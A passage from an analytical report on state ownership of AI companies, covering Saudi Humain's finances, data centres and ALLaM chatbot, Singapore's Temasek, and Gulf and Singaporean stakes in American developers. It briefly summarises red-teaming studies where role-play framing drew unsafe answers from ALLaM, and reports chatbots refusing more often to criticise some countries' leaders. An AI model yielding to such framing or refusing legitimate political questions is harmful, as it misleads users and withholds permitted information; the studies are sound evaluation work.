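PIF owns about 59 percent of Humain, including its indirect stake through Aramco, and the government owns about 40 percent. The deal raised private ownership from zero to 1.2 percent, held by Aramco's public shareholders. Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor of PIF, said the deal would expand private participation in the fund's companies.

On paper, Aramco's 49 percent stake in Humain would normally let it block PIF from changing the company's constitution, because Saudi company law requires at least two-thirds of the votes for such a change. But the government controls Aramco, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, became Aramco's chairman in 2019. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reprints the closing announcement, which covers cash, assets and staff but not votes, board seats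 or vetoes.

Bebchuk and colleagues' formula suggests that an owner with 98.8 percent has little reason to favour itself at the company's expense. For a political benefit worth 1 billion riyals, it would accept a loss of only about 12 million in total value. But the formula leaves out people who own no shares, such as the chatbot's users or the victims of someone who misuses a model. It also treats the state as one person, whereas a crown prince who gains prestige from an enormous data centre does not pay for it himself.

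Humain is one of more than a hundred companies that PIF has set up since 2017. The crown prince chairs the board that sets the strategy for all of them. In April, PIF (2026) announced a new five-year strategy that sorts its investments into three portfolios: one for developing domestic industries, one for managing large strategic companies and one for financial returns abroad. The announcement does not place Humain in any of them. PIF also promised higher returns, more efficient investment and more private capital. Humain has since had to look for private capital.

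### Three gigawatts

Humain's largest projects are data centres. The November announcement gives a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030. Two months earlier, Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, had reported targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. Aramco's computing assets may account for some of the increase in the 2030 target.

All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, so Humain plans to build more than six times that in about four years. In 2025, when the total was a little lower, more than 20 companies had built it, according to the communications ministry in MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Strengthens Its Global Position in Artificial Intelligence*. Humain's own projects are at very different stages:

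| Project | Size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD systems | Unknown | Running and serving customers |
| More Nvidia systems | Up to 84 MW | First ones due by the end of 2026, others in 2027 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast | 100 MW of a planned 1,500 MW | Construction has begun |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain is inviting bids |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 MW from 2027, 1,000 MW by 2030 | Planned |
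| Largest campus | 6,000 MW | A contractor has joined to help plan the infrastructure |

Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) does not report how much power the AMD systems use, so Humain's operating capacity is unknown. The company has probably missed its first deadline. Amin said in August 2025 that data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, of up to 100 megawatts each, would open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). But the company was still looking for a builder for a Riyadh site in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), though this may not be the site that Amin meant. Humain told Bloomberg in September that its plans were on schedule despite the war with Iran.

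Nvidia's expansion with Humain, of up to 84 megawatts, would use about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, Humain would need nearly a million chips to reach its 3-gigawatt target. The American licence it received in November 2025, identical to G42's, covered 35,000.

### Money from other parts of the state

Aramco agreed to put 9.9 billion riyals (2.6 billion dollars) in cash into Humain during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. If Aramco had paid only the cash for its 49 percent stake, Humain would be worth about 20 billion riyals. The valuation is higher if the other assets have any value, but neither shareholder has published it.

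A week after the deal closed, the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra, agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals (667 million dollars), as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan of up to 1.1 billion riyals is for chips that use about 25 megawatts, and another of up to 1.4 billion is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Infra and Humain have not disclosed the interest rate or how much Humain has drawn.

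Infra's published lending conditions require a project to be in a designated area, have access to the national fibre network and undersea cables, and meet standards for reliability and efficient use of power. Customers must have signed for at least half of the capacity, or be close to signing, before the financing is complete. These conditions protect the lender against an empty or badly built data centre but do not cover what customers do with the computers.

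Humain's funding is small compared with the cost of its plan. The chip loan comes to about 11.7 million dollars a megawatt, and the Riyadh building, at an estimated 1 billion dollars, adds another 10 million a megawatt. At those prices, 3 gigawatts would cost about 65 billion dollars. Aramco's cash, the two loans and a 2.5-billion-dollar data-centre fund that Humain hopes to raise total less than 6 billion. Customers and partners will pay for some of the rest, but even with assets of more than 900 billion dollars, PIF could not cover the difference without giving up other projects.

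Kurt Davis Jr. of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has instructed its companies to draw less on the state. In Kornai's terms, PIF wants to harden a soft budget constraint. So far this has changed little in practice, because Aramco and Infra also belong to the state. If Humain ran out of money, the government would still have to choose between rescuing it and accepting the embarrassing failure of a company the crown prince chairs.

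Selling shares to the public would be a more serious change. Amin has said he wants to list Humain in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and he is assembling a team to prepare. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that the company has not set a definite timetable or size for the offering. Davis points out that outsiders who bought shares in a 2029 listing would be investing before most of the construction spending had taken place.

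Tighter budgets also make Humain more dependent on customers who can pay. If the fund had plenty of money, Humain could build computing capacity mainly for Saudi ministries and Arabic models. Because it must borrow and then list its shares, it needs large tenants with good credit, many of which are foreign.

Humain is also using its investments to find data-centre tenants. Amin says that its planned venture fund of at least 10 billion dollars will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Chinese cities set similar conditions through reinvestment quotas. Humain has also bought a stake in Elon Musk's xAI.

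### Aramco as owner and customer

Aramco expects to run industrial AI on Humain's computers. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, says technology has brought the company 11.3 billion dollars in value since 2023, by its own measure, with a significant part coming from AI.

Aramco is now Humain's shareholder, supplier of assets and customer. The state owns nearly all of both companies, so if Aramco paid too much or too little for computing, money would move between them without harming the state much. After a listing, Humain's new shareholders would lose if Aramco received computing below cost.

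### ALLaM and Humain Chat

Humain now promotes ALLaM, an Arabic model that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency that also regulates data, started. SDAIA developed it in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ALLaM* that the models had gone through comprehensive safety training but might still produce toxic or biased text, and told developers to run their own safety tests before using the models.

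The state has released only part of the ALLaM family. Before Humain existed, SDAIA published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter preview under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Humain built its public chatbot, Humain Chat, on the larger ALLaM 34B. Nacar (2025) tested that model in August 2025 for *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, when the public had no access to its weights or a programming interface and could use it only through the chatbot. The state backed both releases, but SDAIA, an agency encouraging research, gave its small model away, while Humain, a company with a product, kept its better one.

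Three outside studies give some idea of how safe the models are:

- Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, had human experts attack seven models with 801 Arabic prompts. The small open ALLaM answered safely 58 percent of the time, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 54 percent. When attackers disguised a request as a story or role play, 70 percent of ALLaM's answers were unsafe.
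- Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, used 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five dialects. It tested ALLaM 2 and other Arabic models, and found that a model's safety in standard Arabic does not predict how its safety will change in dialect. The study also points out that ALLaM's published training methods concentrate on language and culture more than on preventing specific harms.
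- Nacar put 23 prompts to Humain Chat five times each, and three AI models scored the answers. The safety prompts averaged 4.54 out of 5.

Only Nacar tested the model that the Saudi public uses, and that test is the weakest of the three. Its score of 4.54 averages safety with accuracy, fluency and obedience to instructions, so a well-written answer raises it. One of the safety prompts asked who was the first human to have lived in the future. Abed and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, caught only about 22 percent of unsafe answers, which is a reason to distrust scores from AI judges, although Nacar used newer ones. The first study has a different problem, which is that one of its authors, M Saiful Bari, is also the first author of the ALLaM paper.

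Humain does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework. It was founded a year after the Seoul summit and did not sign the commitments made there. Its ALLaM model is too far behind the strongest models for those commitments to cover it, so the lack of a published framework matters more for Humain's data centres, where a customer might train a much stronger model.

### Criticising the chairman

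Humain opened the chatbot to users in Saudi Arabia in August 2025 and promised to extend it to the region and then the world. The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025) quotes the company describing ALLaM as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that the service complies with Saudi data protection rules. The company has not said which political subjects, if any, the chatbot must avoid.

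Gizmodo considers it obvious that the chatbot follows government censorship, because it originated at SDAIA and because of how the kingdom generally treats speech. This is a reasonable guess, but it is not based on a test of the chatbot's answers. Saudi law would probably produce the same result whoever owned the chatbot, since a 2017 counterterrorism law sets prison terms for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute.

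Refusals alone would not settle the matter, because foreign chatbots refuse too. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that major chatbots, including Claude, were more likely to refuse to criticise leaders of restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. A fair test would put the same Arabic questions about Saudi and other leaders to Humain Chat and several foreign chatbots. If Humain Chat was more protective than the others only of its chairman and his family, that would point to its owner or to Saudi law. Distinguishing between them would require a privately owned chatbot that operates under the same law. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison.

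### Who may rent the chips

Most of the known rules on Humain's customers come from the US government, which attached security and reporting conditions to Humain's chip licence. Amin acknowledged in August 2025 that the company's chip supplies depended on US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Humain does not seem to have published its own policy on screening customers or on what they may train.

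A few of Humain's customers are known. The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Smaller Saudi firms in oil, finance and manufacturing can buy a ready-made system, described in Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Humain has not named the American company that will get 50 of the 84 megawatts of new Nvidia systems, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Without the name, outsiders cannot tell whether the company will use its roughly 16,000 chips to train models or to run them.

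### Who could refuse

Mohammed bin Salman could order Humain to adopt a safety framework, whereas Zhipu's eight city funds would have to agree among themselves before they could press that company for one. He chairs Humain, PIF, SDAIA and the National Development Fund, which oversees Infra. If he decided that an outside laboratory must test every model trained in a Humain data centre, the company, its majority owner, the data regulator and the lender would all receive the same instruction. Hart and colleagues' model gives some support to state ownership of this kind, since a state that owns a facility can forbid cost cuts that harm the public. A state with 98.8 percent of the shares also bears nearly all the cost of safety precautions.

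Nothing published so far shows him using this power for safety. The launch announcement, PIF's new strategy and the Aramco announcement set goals for capacity, returns, talent and exports, but none for testing models. Internal rules may exist.

The same posts also support the opposite view. A Humain manager who thought a launch was unsafe would have to persuade the head of government, and every Saudi body the manager might appeal to answers to the same man. At G42, Microsoft has a board seat, contractual audit rights and control of the cloud that G42's systems run on, while Humain's only minority shareholder is a company that the Saudi government controls. Only outsiders can refuse Humain something, namely American officials, chip suppliers, foreign tenants and, eventually, investors. They have reason to care about Chinese access to the chips and about repayment, but much less reason to care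 what the chatbot tells Saudis.

This second view fits the known facts better, but those facts concern how the company is organised. Nobody has documented a dangerous decision at Humain that an independent director would have stopped. A New York listing would bring audited accounts and an audit committee of independent directors. It would not necessarily bring a board with a majority of independent directors, because American exchanges exempt companies with a majority shareholder from that requirement.

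## Temasek and Singapore's separation of ownership from direction

Humain's chairman also leads the Saudi government, the fund that owns most of Humain, and the agency that regulates the country's data. Singapore tries to keep such roles apart. Its government owns all of Temasek, an investment company with large stakes in the country's main telecoms operator, its biggest bank and its main defence manufacturer. But ministers say they do not choose Temasek's investments, and Temasek says it does not run the companies it invests in.

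### One shareholder and two keys

The government set up Temasek in 1974 to take over its shares in about 35 companies. Its only shareholder is the Minister for Finance, a corporate body under a 1959 law, so the shares belong to the office and not to the politician who holds it. Temasek (2026) says that it owns its assets and does not manage money for the government. GIC, a separate state company, manages the government's own reserves.

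Although a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's board at will, Singapore's finance minister can appoint or remove Temasek's directors only if the president agrees. Voters elect the president separately from parliament. The board picks the chief executive, also with the president's agreement. Temasek calls this consent the "second key".

The president also has to approve any draw on past reserves. Singapore's Ministry of Finance defines these in *What comprises the reserves and who manages them* as the reserves accumulated during previous terms of government. For example, if Temasek's reserves are exactly what they were when the current government took office, and it sells a company worth S$10 billion to a ministry for S$6 billion, it gives away S$4 billion of past reserves and needs the president's approval. If the company's market value instead drops to S$6 billion and Temasek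 sells at that price, it loses the same amount without making a draw.

The rule therefore stops a government from raiding Temasek but doesn't prevent bad investments. In 2022 Temasek wrote off its entire US$275 million investment in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which did not require the president's approval. Lawrence Wong, then finance minister, told parliament that the loss was disappointing and had damaged Temasek's reputation. Temasek later cut the pay of the managers responsible. The president also has no say over how Temasek's portfolio companies test AI models.

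Singapore's ministers have a reason to want Temasek to be profitable, because the government may spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects from Temasek, GIC and the central bank. A minister who pressed Temasek into unprofitable favours would leave less money for future budgets, though the shortfall might not show until a successor took office. Because the spending limit depends on expected returns, a bad year on the stock market does not force Temasek to sell assets.

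### How Temasek uses its votes

In 2024, Temasek wrote in *Governance and Leadership* that it does not direct its portfolio companies' "business decisions or operations", though its shares would allow it much more control.

| Company | Temasek's stake, March 2026 | Approximate value | What Temasek can do with its votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singtel (telecoms) | 52% | S$42 billion | Elect the board |
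| ST Engineering (defence and engineering) | 51% | S$17 billion | Elect the board |
| DBS (banking) | 28% | S$45 billion | Block changes to the constitution |
| Keppel (infrastructure and asset management) | 21% | S$4 billion | Block such changes if turnout is below 84% |

The finance minister also holds a special share in ST Engineering directly rather than through Temasek. The company needs the minister's approval for certain decisions listed in its constitution. The share resembles the Chinese golden share at ByteDance's subsidiary, but it protects a defence supplier, and Singapore's government already controls ST Engineering.

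Temasek uses its votes mainly to shape boards. It wants most directors to be independent, and it asks for seats for its own employees where it thinks this is appropriate. It presses companies to tie executives' pay to performance and to keep debt manageable, and it reviews their strategy with them. It will invest more if it considers the plan commercially sound.

In March 2026 Temasek also organised a five-day AI course at Stanford University for more than 70 executives and officials, including leaders of its portfolio companies and members of the government. Officials have long moved into such companies. *A study on the corporate governance of Singapore firms* (2006) examines the appointment of senior officials as managers and directors, which it calls a corporatist model.

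Temasek did much to shape the shipyard group Seatrium without formally giving orders. Sembcorp Marine and Keppel's offshore business both built oil rigs and had suffered from a long downturn since 2015. In 2020 Temasek supported the separation of Sembcorp Marine from its parent, Sembcorp Industries, in which Temasek also had a large stake. It then invested about S$1.1 billion in Sembcorp Marine and encouraged the company to merge with Keppel's offshore business, which it did in 2023.

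Temasek reports that the combined market value of Sembcorp Industries, Keppel and Seatrium rose from about S$14 billion in June 2020 to more than S$40 billion by March 2026. The pandemic had depressed share prices in June 2020, so the comparison probably makes the restructuring look better than it was. But the two rival groups probably would not have agreed to the merger without a large shareholder in common.

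### Three units

In August 2025 Temasek (2025) announced that it would divide the management of its portfolio among three wholly owned companies. The change took effect on 1 April 2026.

| Unit | What it manages | Share of portfolio | Return a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temasek Singapore | Large stakes, usually at least 20%, in Singapore-based companies | 43% | 8.1% |
| Temasek Global Investments | Direct investments abroad, mostly minority stakes | 38% | 7.6% |
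| Temasek Partnership Solutions | Outside funds, joint investments and asset managers | 19% | 7.7% |

A fourth company, Temasek International, handles risk, legal and other shared functions. Temasek's managers explain the split by saying that owning a national port requires different skills from owning a small stake in an American software firm. The three units have the same board and chief executive above them, so the split does not change who controls the money.

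Temasek's division into units makes it easier to see where it has power. Nearly all of its large voting stakes are in Temasek Singapore, whose job is to make companies more competitive abroad while keeping them "rooted in Singapore". This aim is national as well as commercial, because an owner interested only in returns would not mind if a company moved its headquarters. Temasek's stakes in AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are in the global unit, where it rarely has enough votes to decide anything.

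### A railway

The train operator SMRT is the clearest case in which Temasek put public service ahead of ordinary investment. When SMRT listed in 2000, Temasek kept a majority stake. In December 2011 two large breakdowns stranded commuters. A committee of inquiry found shortcomings in maintenance, and the transport regulator fined SMRT S$2 million. Another breakdown in 2015 affected more than 400,000 people.

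In 2016 the regulator agreed to buy SMRT's trains and other operating assets and to share part of its future profits and shortfalls. Temasek then offered about S$1.18 billion for the 46 percent of SMRT it did not own. It argued that an unlisted company could concentrate on safe and reliable trains, with less pressure for short-term results. A buyer seeking only profit would have had little reason to pay a premium for a train operator whose profits the regulator had just limited.

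The case also complicates Hart and colleagues' argument that public ownership prevents harmful cost-cutting. The state already owned 54 percent of SMRT through Temasek during the breakdowns, but Temasek left maintenance to the company. A firm that the state owns but refuses to direct can cut corners much as a private one would. An AI developer with a hands-off state shareholder would be just as free to shorten its safety tests.

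Full ownership did not solve the problem either. In September 2024 a failure on one of SMRT's lines disrupted service for six days, and the regulator fined the company S$2.4 million. Any benefit of removing shareholders who want quarterly profits is hard to separate from the effects of new trains, more maintenance spending and tighter regulation.

Temasek has also put commercial considerations ahead of national ambition. Singapore had built up the chipmaker Chartered Semiconductor since the 1980s, but the company repeatedly lost money, and in 2009 Temasek sold its 62 percent stake to an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. China's Big Fund, by contrast, exists to help such companies grow under domestic ownership.

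### How independent is it?

Nobody appears to have documented an order from a minister to Temasek about a particular investment. The law gives Temasek some protection from such orders, and its board has no government nominees. Most of its eleven directors in March 2026 were business leaders.

The people at the top nevertheless know one another well. Teo Chee Hean, who became Temasek's chairman in October 2025, had left the cabinet a few months earlier. The finance minister at the time, Lawrence Wong, was also prime minister. The president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, had been in the cabinet until 2023. The three men whose consent the system requires had therefore served together in government. Ho Ching, who ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, is married to Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister for nearly all of that period.

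None of this proves that ministers direct Temasek, but it means they would seldom need to. Temasek's board and managers also meet the finance minister every year to review performance and investment strategies. A former cabinet minister can tell from such a meeting what the government would like, even if no one asks for it.

The Anchor Fund is more direct evidence of shared aims. The government and Temasek set it up together to invest in growing companies that might list in Singapore, whose stock exchange has struggled to attract them. Two asset managers in Temasek's portfolio are running its second tranche of S$1.5 billion. The investments may be profitable, but supporting the local exchange is government policy.

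Temasek has commercial reasons to insist on its independence, since foreign governments scrutinise state investors more closely than private ones. It learned this in January 2006, when a group it led bought control of Shin Corp, a Thai telecoms company, from the family of Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. The sale set off protests, and the army overthrew Thaksin that September. According to GlobalCapital's *Singapore clarifies Temasek controversy*, a Singaporean minister, Lim Hwee Hua, said many countries misunderstood the relationship between Temasek and the finance ministry. In 2008 Temasek supported the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of conduct for state investors that the International Monetary Fund helped draw up.

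### Studies of government-linked companies

Government-linked companies (GLCs) are Singaporean companies in which the state has a controlling or large stake. If ministers used them for political purposes, investors should value them less than similar private firms. *Government Ownership and the Performance of Government-Linked Companies* (Ang and Ding, 2006) compared GLCs with a control group of other Singaporean companies and found that the GLCs had higher valuations and better corporate governance. The result held after controlling for profitability, debt, size and foreign ownership. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance and Valuation of GLCs in Singapore* (Ang and Ding, 2001), measured governance with an index of corporate governance and transparency.

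Ramírez and Tan (2004), in a study for the International Monetary Fund, wrote that Singapore's government believes competition matters more for efficiency than ownership does. They noted that government-linked companies (GLCs) compete with private and multinational firms, and sometimes with one another, and that the state has not used them to create jobs. They found that investors valued GLCs about 20 percent more highly than comparable private firms, but found no good evidence that GLCs borrowed more easily.

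This is a long way from the Italian steelworks in Shleifer and Vishny's account. Even so, the higher valuations have several possible explanations:

- Temasek may pick better directors and managers.
- Investors may expect the state to rescue a GLC in trouble, which is what a soft budget constraint would look like from the outside.
- Many GLCs run ports, telephone networks or other businesses with few competitors.
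- A government that keeps a large stake has more to lose from hurting its companies. *Do government linked companies underperform* discusses this as a credible signal that the state will not take wealth from other shareholders.

The governance scores are weaker evidence than the valuations. Temasek asks its companies for independent directors and clear reporting, and governance indexes tend to reward both. SMRT could have scored well on both while its tracks deteriorated. The comparisons also use data from around the turn of the century, when Temasek had about 90 percent of its money in Singapore-based companies, compared with 43 percent now.

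### Why it copies badly

*The State as Shareholder*, from the Centre for Governance, Institutions and Organisations at the National University of Singapore's business school, credits Temasek with helping to turn Singapore from a developing country into a developed one. After 2013, Chinese officials studied Temasek when they planned new companies to hold state capital. Indonesia cited Temasek as a model for Danantara, the fund it launched in 2025.

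The legal scholars Tan Cheng-Han, Dan Puchniak and Umakanth Varottil argue that the model would be hard to transplant because it relies on Singapore's history and institutions. A government can copy the holding company and its charter in a few months, but it would have more difficulty reproducing courts that foreign investors trust, low corruption, or ministers who expect to be in office long enough to benefit from patient investment. The first chief executive of Indonesia's Danantara was also the country's investment minister, so the fund began without the separation between ownership and direction.

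Like Temasek, Malaysia's state investment company, Khazanah, holds stakes in leading national firms, and the prime minister chairs its board. After voters removed Malaysia's governing coalition in 2018, the new prime minister criticised Khazanah, and all its directors offered to resign. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no new governing party has had the chance to replace Temasek's directors. The Singaporean president's power to block such changes is therefore untested after a change of governing party, when it would matter most.

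An argument from institutions could also be made for any successful state company, because every country has its own peculiarities. It would be more convincing with evidence of which institution was responsible. SMRT's record suggests that even in Singapore the holding company was not enough, and that a regulator with the power to fine SMRT and take over its assets mattered more.

### S$518 billion, 6 percent of it in AI

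Temasek's portfolio reached a record S$518 billion, about US$401 billion, in March 2026. *Temasek portfolio value hits record S$518b* (Tan and Lim, 2026) attributes most of the year's S$49 billion increase to Temasek's Singapore-based companies. The war in the Middle East reduced the portfolio's value by about 2 percent in the last month of the financial year.

About 6 percent of Temasek's portfolio, or S$31 billion, is in AI. This includes energy, chips, cloud computing, models and applications, but not the AI businesses of the Singapore-based companies. Temasek wants to raise the share to between 10 and 15 percent by the end of March 2031. If the portfolio kept growing at 7.1 percent a year, its average return over the past decade, it would be worth about S$730 billion by then, and the target would require S$73 billion to S$110 billion in AI. Rising share prices could supply some of the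 increase without new investment.

Temasek's managers plan to invest in large established companies, young AI firms, data centres and power supplies, and older businesses that use AI well. Temasek caps early-stage investments of all kinds at 6 percent of its portfolio, which means much of the growth has to come from bigger companies. It has also joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX in a partnership that invests in AI infrastructure.

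Temasek has been selling assets at home. In 2026 its portfolio company ST Telemedia agreed to sell the remaining 82 percent of its data-centre business to Singtel and the American investment firm KKR for S$6.6 billion. Temasek had an interest in both the seller and one of the buyers, much as Sheikh Tahnoon did when MGX bought into G42's data centres. KKR's participation provides some outside check on the price. It also means that the Singaporean state is reducing its ownership of data centres while the Gulf states are spending heavily to increase theirs.

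### Public agencies build the models and the tests

Singapore's best-known language model, SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), comes from AI Singapore, a research programme hosted by the National University of Singapore. The government launched the programme in 2017 through its National Research Foundation. The model has no connection to Temasek's shareholdings. AI Singapore has no shares, and the state influences it through grants and the research goals attached to them.

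The programme released its first models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in 2023. Most large models learn mainly from English text, so AI Singapore trained these from scratch with much more material in languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. It builds later versions by further training open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on regional text. This is far cheaper, but each version inherits the strengths, blind spots and often the licence terms of its base model.

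In December 2023 Singapore announced a S$70 million programme to develop SEA-LION and related models. Temasek's AI holdings are worth more than 400 times that amount. AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION's weights, so companies and governments in the region can adapt the models without paying. Singapore has much the same reasons as Abu Dhabi to give models away.

Other public bodies handle safety. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, writes voluntary guidance for developers, including a framework for AI agents issued in January 2026. It also created AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists that a company can run on its own system. The company can use the results as evidence for its claims about matters such as fairness and robustness, but AI Verify does not certify that a system is safe. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests language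 models with standard questions and simulated attacks.

In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Its researchers work on ways to test models, design safer ones and check AI-generated content, and they run joint tests with institutes in other countries. The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

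Some of this work concerns risks that American and Chinese developers are likely to miss. In late 2024 IMDA invited experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION and Anthropic's Claude. The experts got biased answers more often in regional languages than in English. In 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting where researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's AI tests are mostly voluntary, unlike China's filing tests.

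Temasek contributes to this system by founding companies. In 2023 it set up Resaro, which tests other firms' AI systems. It also established Aicadium, an AI company that was an early member of the foundation that looks after AI Verify. Both supply services that IMDA wants the market to provide, and neither depends on Temasek using its votes to change a developer's behaviour.

### What Temasek asks of its companies

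Temasek (2026) told reporters in July that speeding up the use of AI was one of its three priorities for its Singapore-based companies. It raises the subject with their boards and managers, adjusts its requests to each business, and gives them access to specialists and leading AI developers. It is also working with the companies on a guide to training their more than 400,000 workers worldwide. One of its companies, Temus, runs AI projects for the others.

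Most of these requests are about adopting AI. Temasek also promotes responsible use through discussions of cybersecurity, governance and training, and examines AI-related risks before it invests. It has gone further with its own staff, setting up a committee to review uses of AI and a security framework for agents. In its published AI strategy, Temasek does not ask developers in its portfolio to test for severe risks or publish a frontier safety framework.

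Temasek already has a way to account for harm to outsiders when it assesses an investment. It adds a notional cost of US$65 for every tonne of carbon dioxide the company emits, and it expects to raise this to US$100 by 2030. A factory emitting 100,000 tonnes a year therefore looks US$6.5 million a year less profitable than it does in its accounts. The harm from a misused AI model is much harder to estimate than the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which may be why Temasek has not published a comparable charge for AI. But before buying shares it could ask simpler questions, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test its models and what it does when they find something dangerous.

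## Gulf and Singaporean stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

*From AI to luxury* (Chan, 2026) reports that Temasek bought shares in two competing American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in the year to March 2026. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have also invested in American developers, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all count as state-backed. The Saudi state owns nearly all of Humain and writes the laws it operates under, whereas in the United States the Gulf and Singaporean governments are a few investors among dozens, and the US government writes the law.

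### MGX

MGX is Abu Dhabi's main buyer of AI shares. Mubadala and G42 helped to found the investment company in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. Its first chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala. MGX invests in data centres, chips, models and software. According to Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets*, it closed a fund of about 50 billion dollars in June 2026, with money from regional sovereign wealth funds, foreign pension funds and other institutions.

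The outside investors will take much of the fund's gains and losses, while MGX chooses the companies. MGX had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before the fund closed, and it has not said whether the fund's investors share in those stakes.

MGX aims to make about $10 billion in deals a year, Semafor reports. Its investment chief sees no conflict in backing three rivals, because he expects OpenAI to lead with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. Temasek's managers also avoid betting on one winner, according to 龙 in *从250亿到750亿，淡马锡加速布局AI*. An investor with stakes in several rivals has less reason to press any one of them to hurry or cut its testing, because it gains little when one takes customers from another. It might also receive confidential information from all of them, but neither the funds nor the developers have published what information they share.

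### The known stakes

Venture investors name funding rounds by letter, so Anthropic's Series F, G and H were three successive sales of new shares.

| State investor | Developer | Purchase | Investor's payment | Role and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 round of $6.6 billion, and later rounds | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX | xAI | Rounds of December 2024 ($6 billion) and January 2026 ($20 billion) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
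| MGX | Anthropic | Series G, February 2026 ($30 billion); Series H, May 2026 ($65 billion) | Undisclosed | Co-led Series G; rights undisclosed |
| Company linked to Mubadala | Anthropic | Existing shares, March 2024 | About $500 million | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | xAI | Same two rounds as MGX | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| QIA | Anthropic | Series F, September 2025 ($13 billion) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
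| Humain | xAI | January 2026 round | $3 billion | Undisclosed |
| GIC | Anthropic | Series F, G and H | Undisclosed | Led Series G with Coatue, co-led Series H; rights undisclosed |
| Temasek | Anthropic | Year to March 2026; Series H | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Temasek | OpenAI | Year to March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

PIF has a stake in xAI through Humain. PIF also owns about 17 percent of Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company that backed xAI in 2024. The table may be incomplete, because a state can invest through another investor's fund without either side announcing it.

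The investors have disclosed few terms in their own statements. QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's Series F but did not state the price or any rights attached. GIC (2026) called its Series F investment significant and said it had led Series G. In its Series H statement, Anthropic named GIC as one of six co-leaders, and MGX and Temasek among 18 other significant investors.

The size of the rounds limits how large the stakes can be. Series F sold about 7.1 percent of Anthropic to all buyers combined, Series G 7.9 percent and Series H 6.7 percent. About 15 billion dollars of Series H came from earlier commitments by cloud companies. If the 24 named investors had split the remaining 50 billion equally, each would have paid about 2.1 billion dollars for 0.2 percent of the company. GIC probably paid more, since it co-led the round.

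### Votes

At each of the three developers, someone else can outvote the state investors. MGX and Temasek bought shares in OpenAI, but its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned xAI since February 2026, and Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Humain, MGX and QIA have therefore exchanged their xAI stakes for much smaller stakes in SpaceX, a listed company that mostly does things other than develop AI.

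Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it listed in New York in November 2026. The offering raised 81 billion dollars at 83 dollars a share and valued the company at 1.5 trillion dollars, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes its classes of stock, which include these four:

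| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
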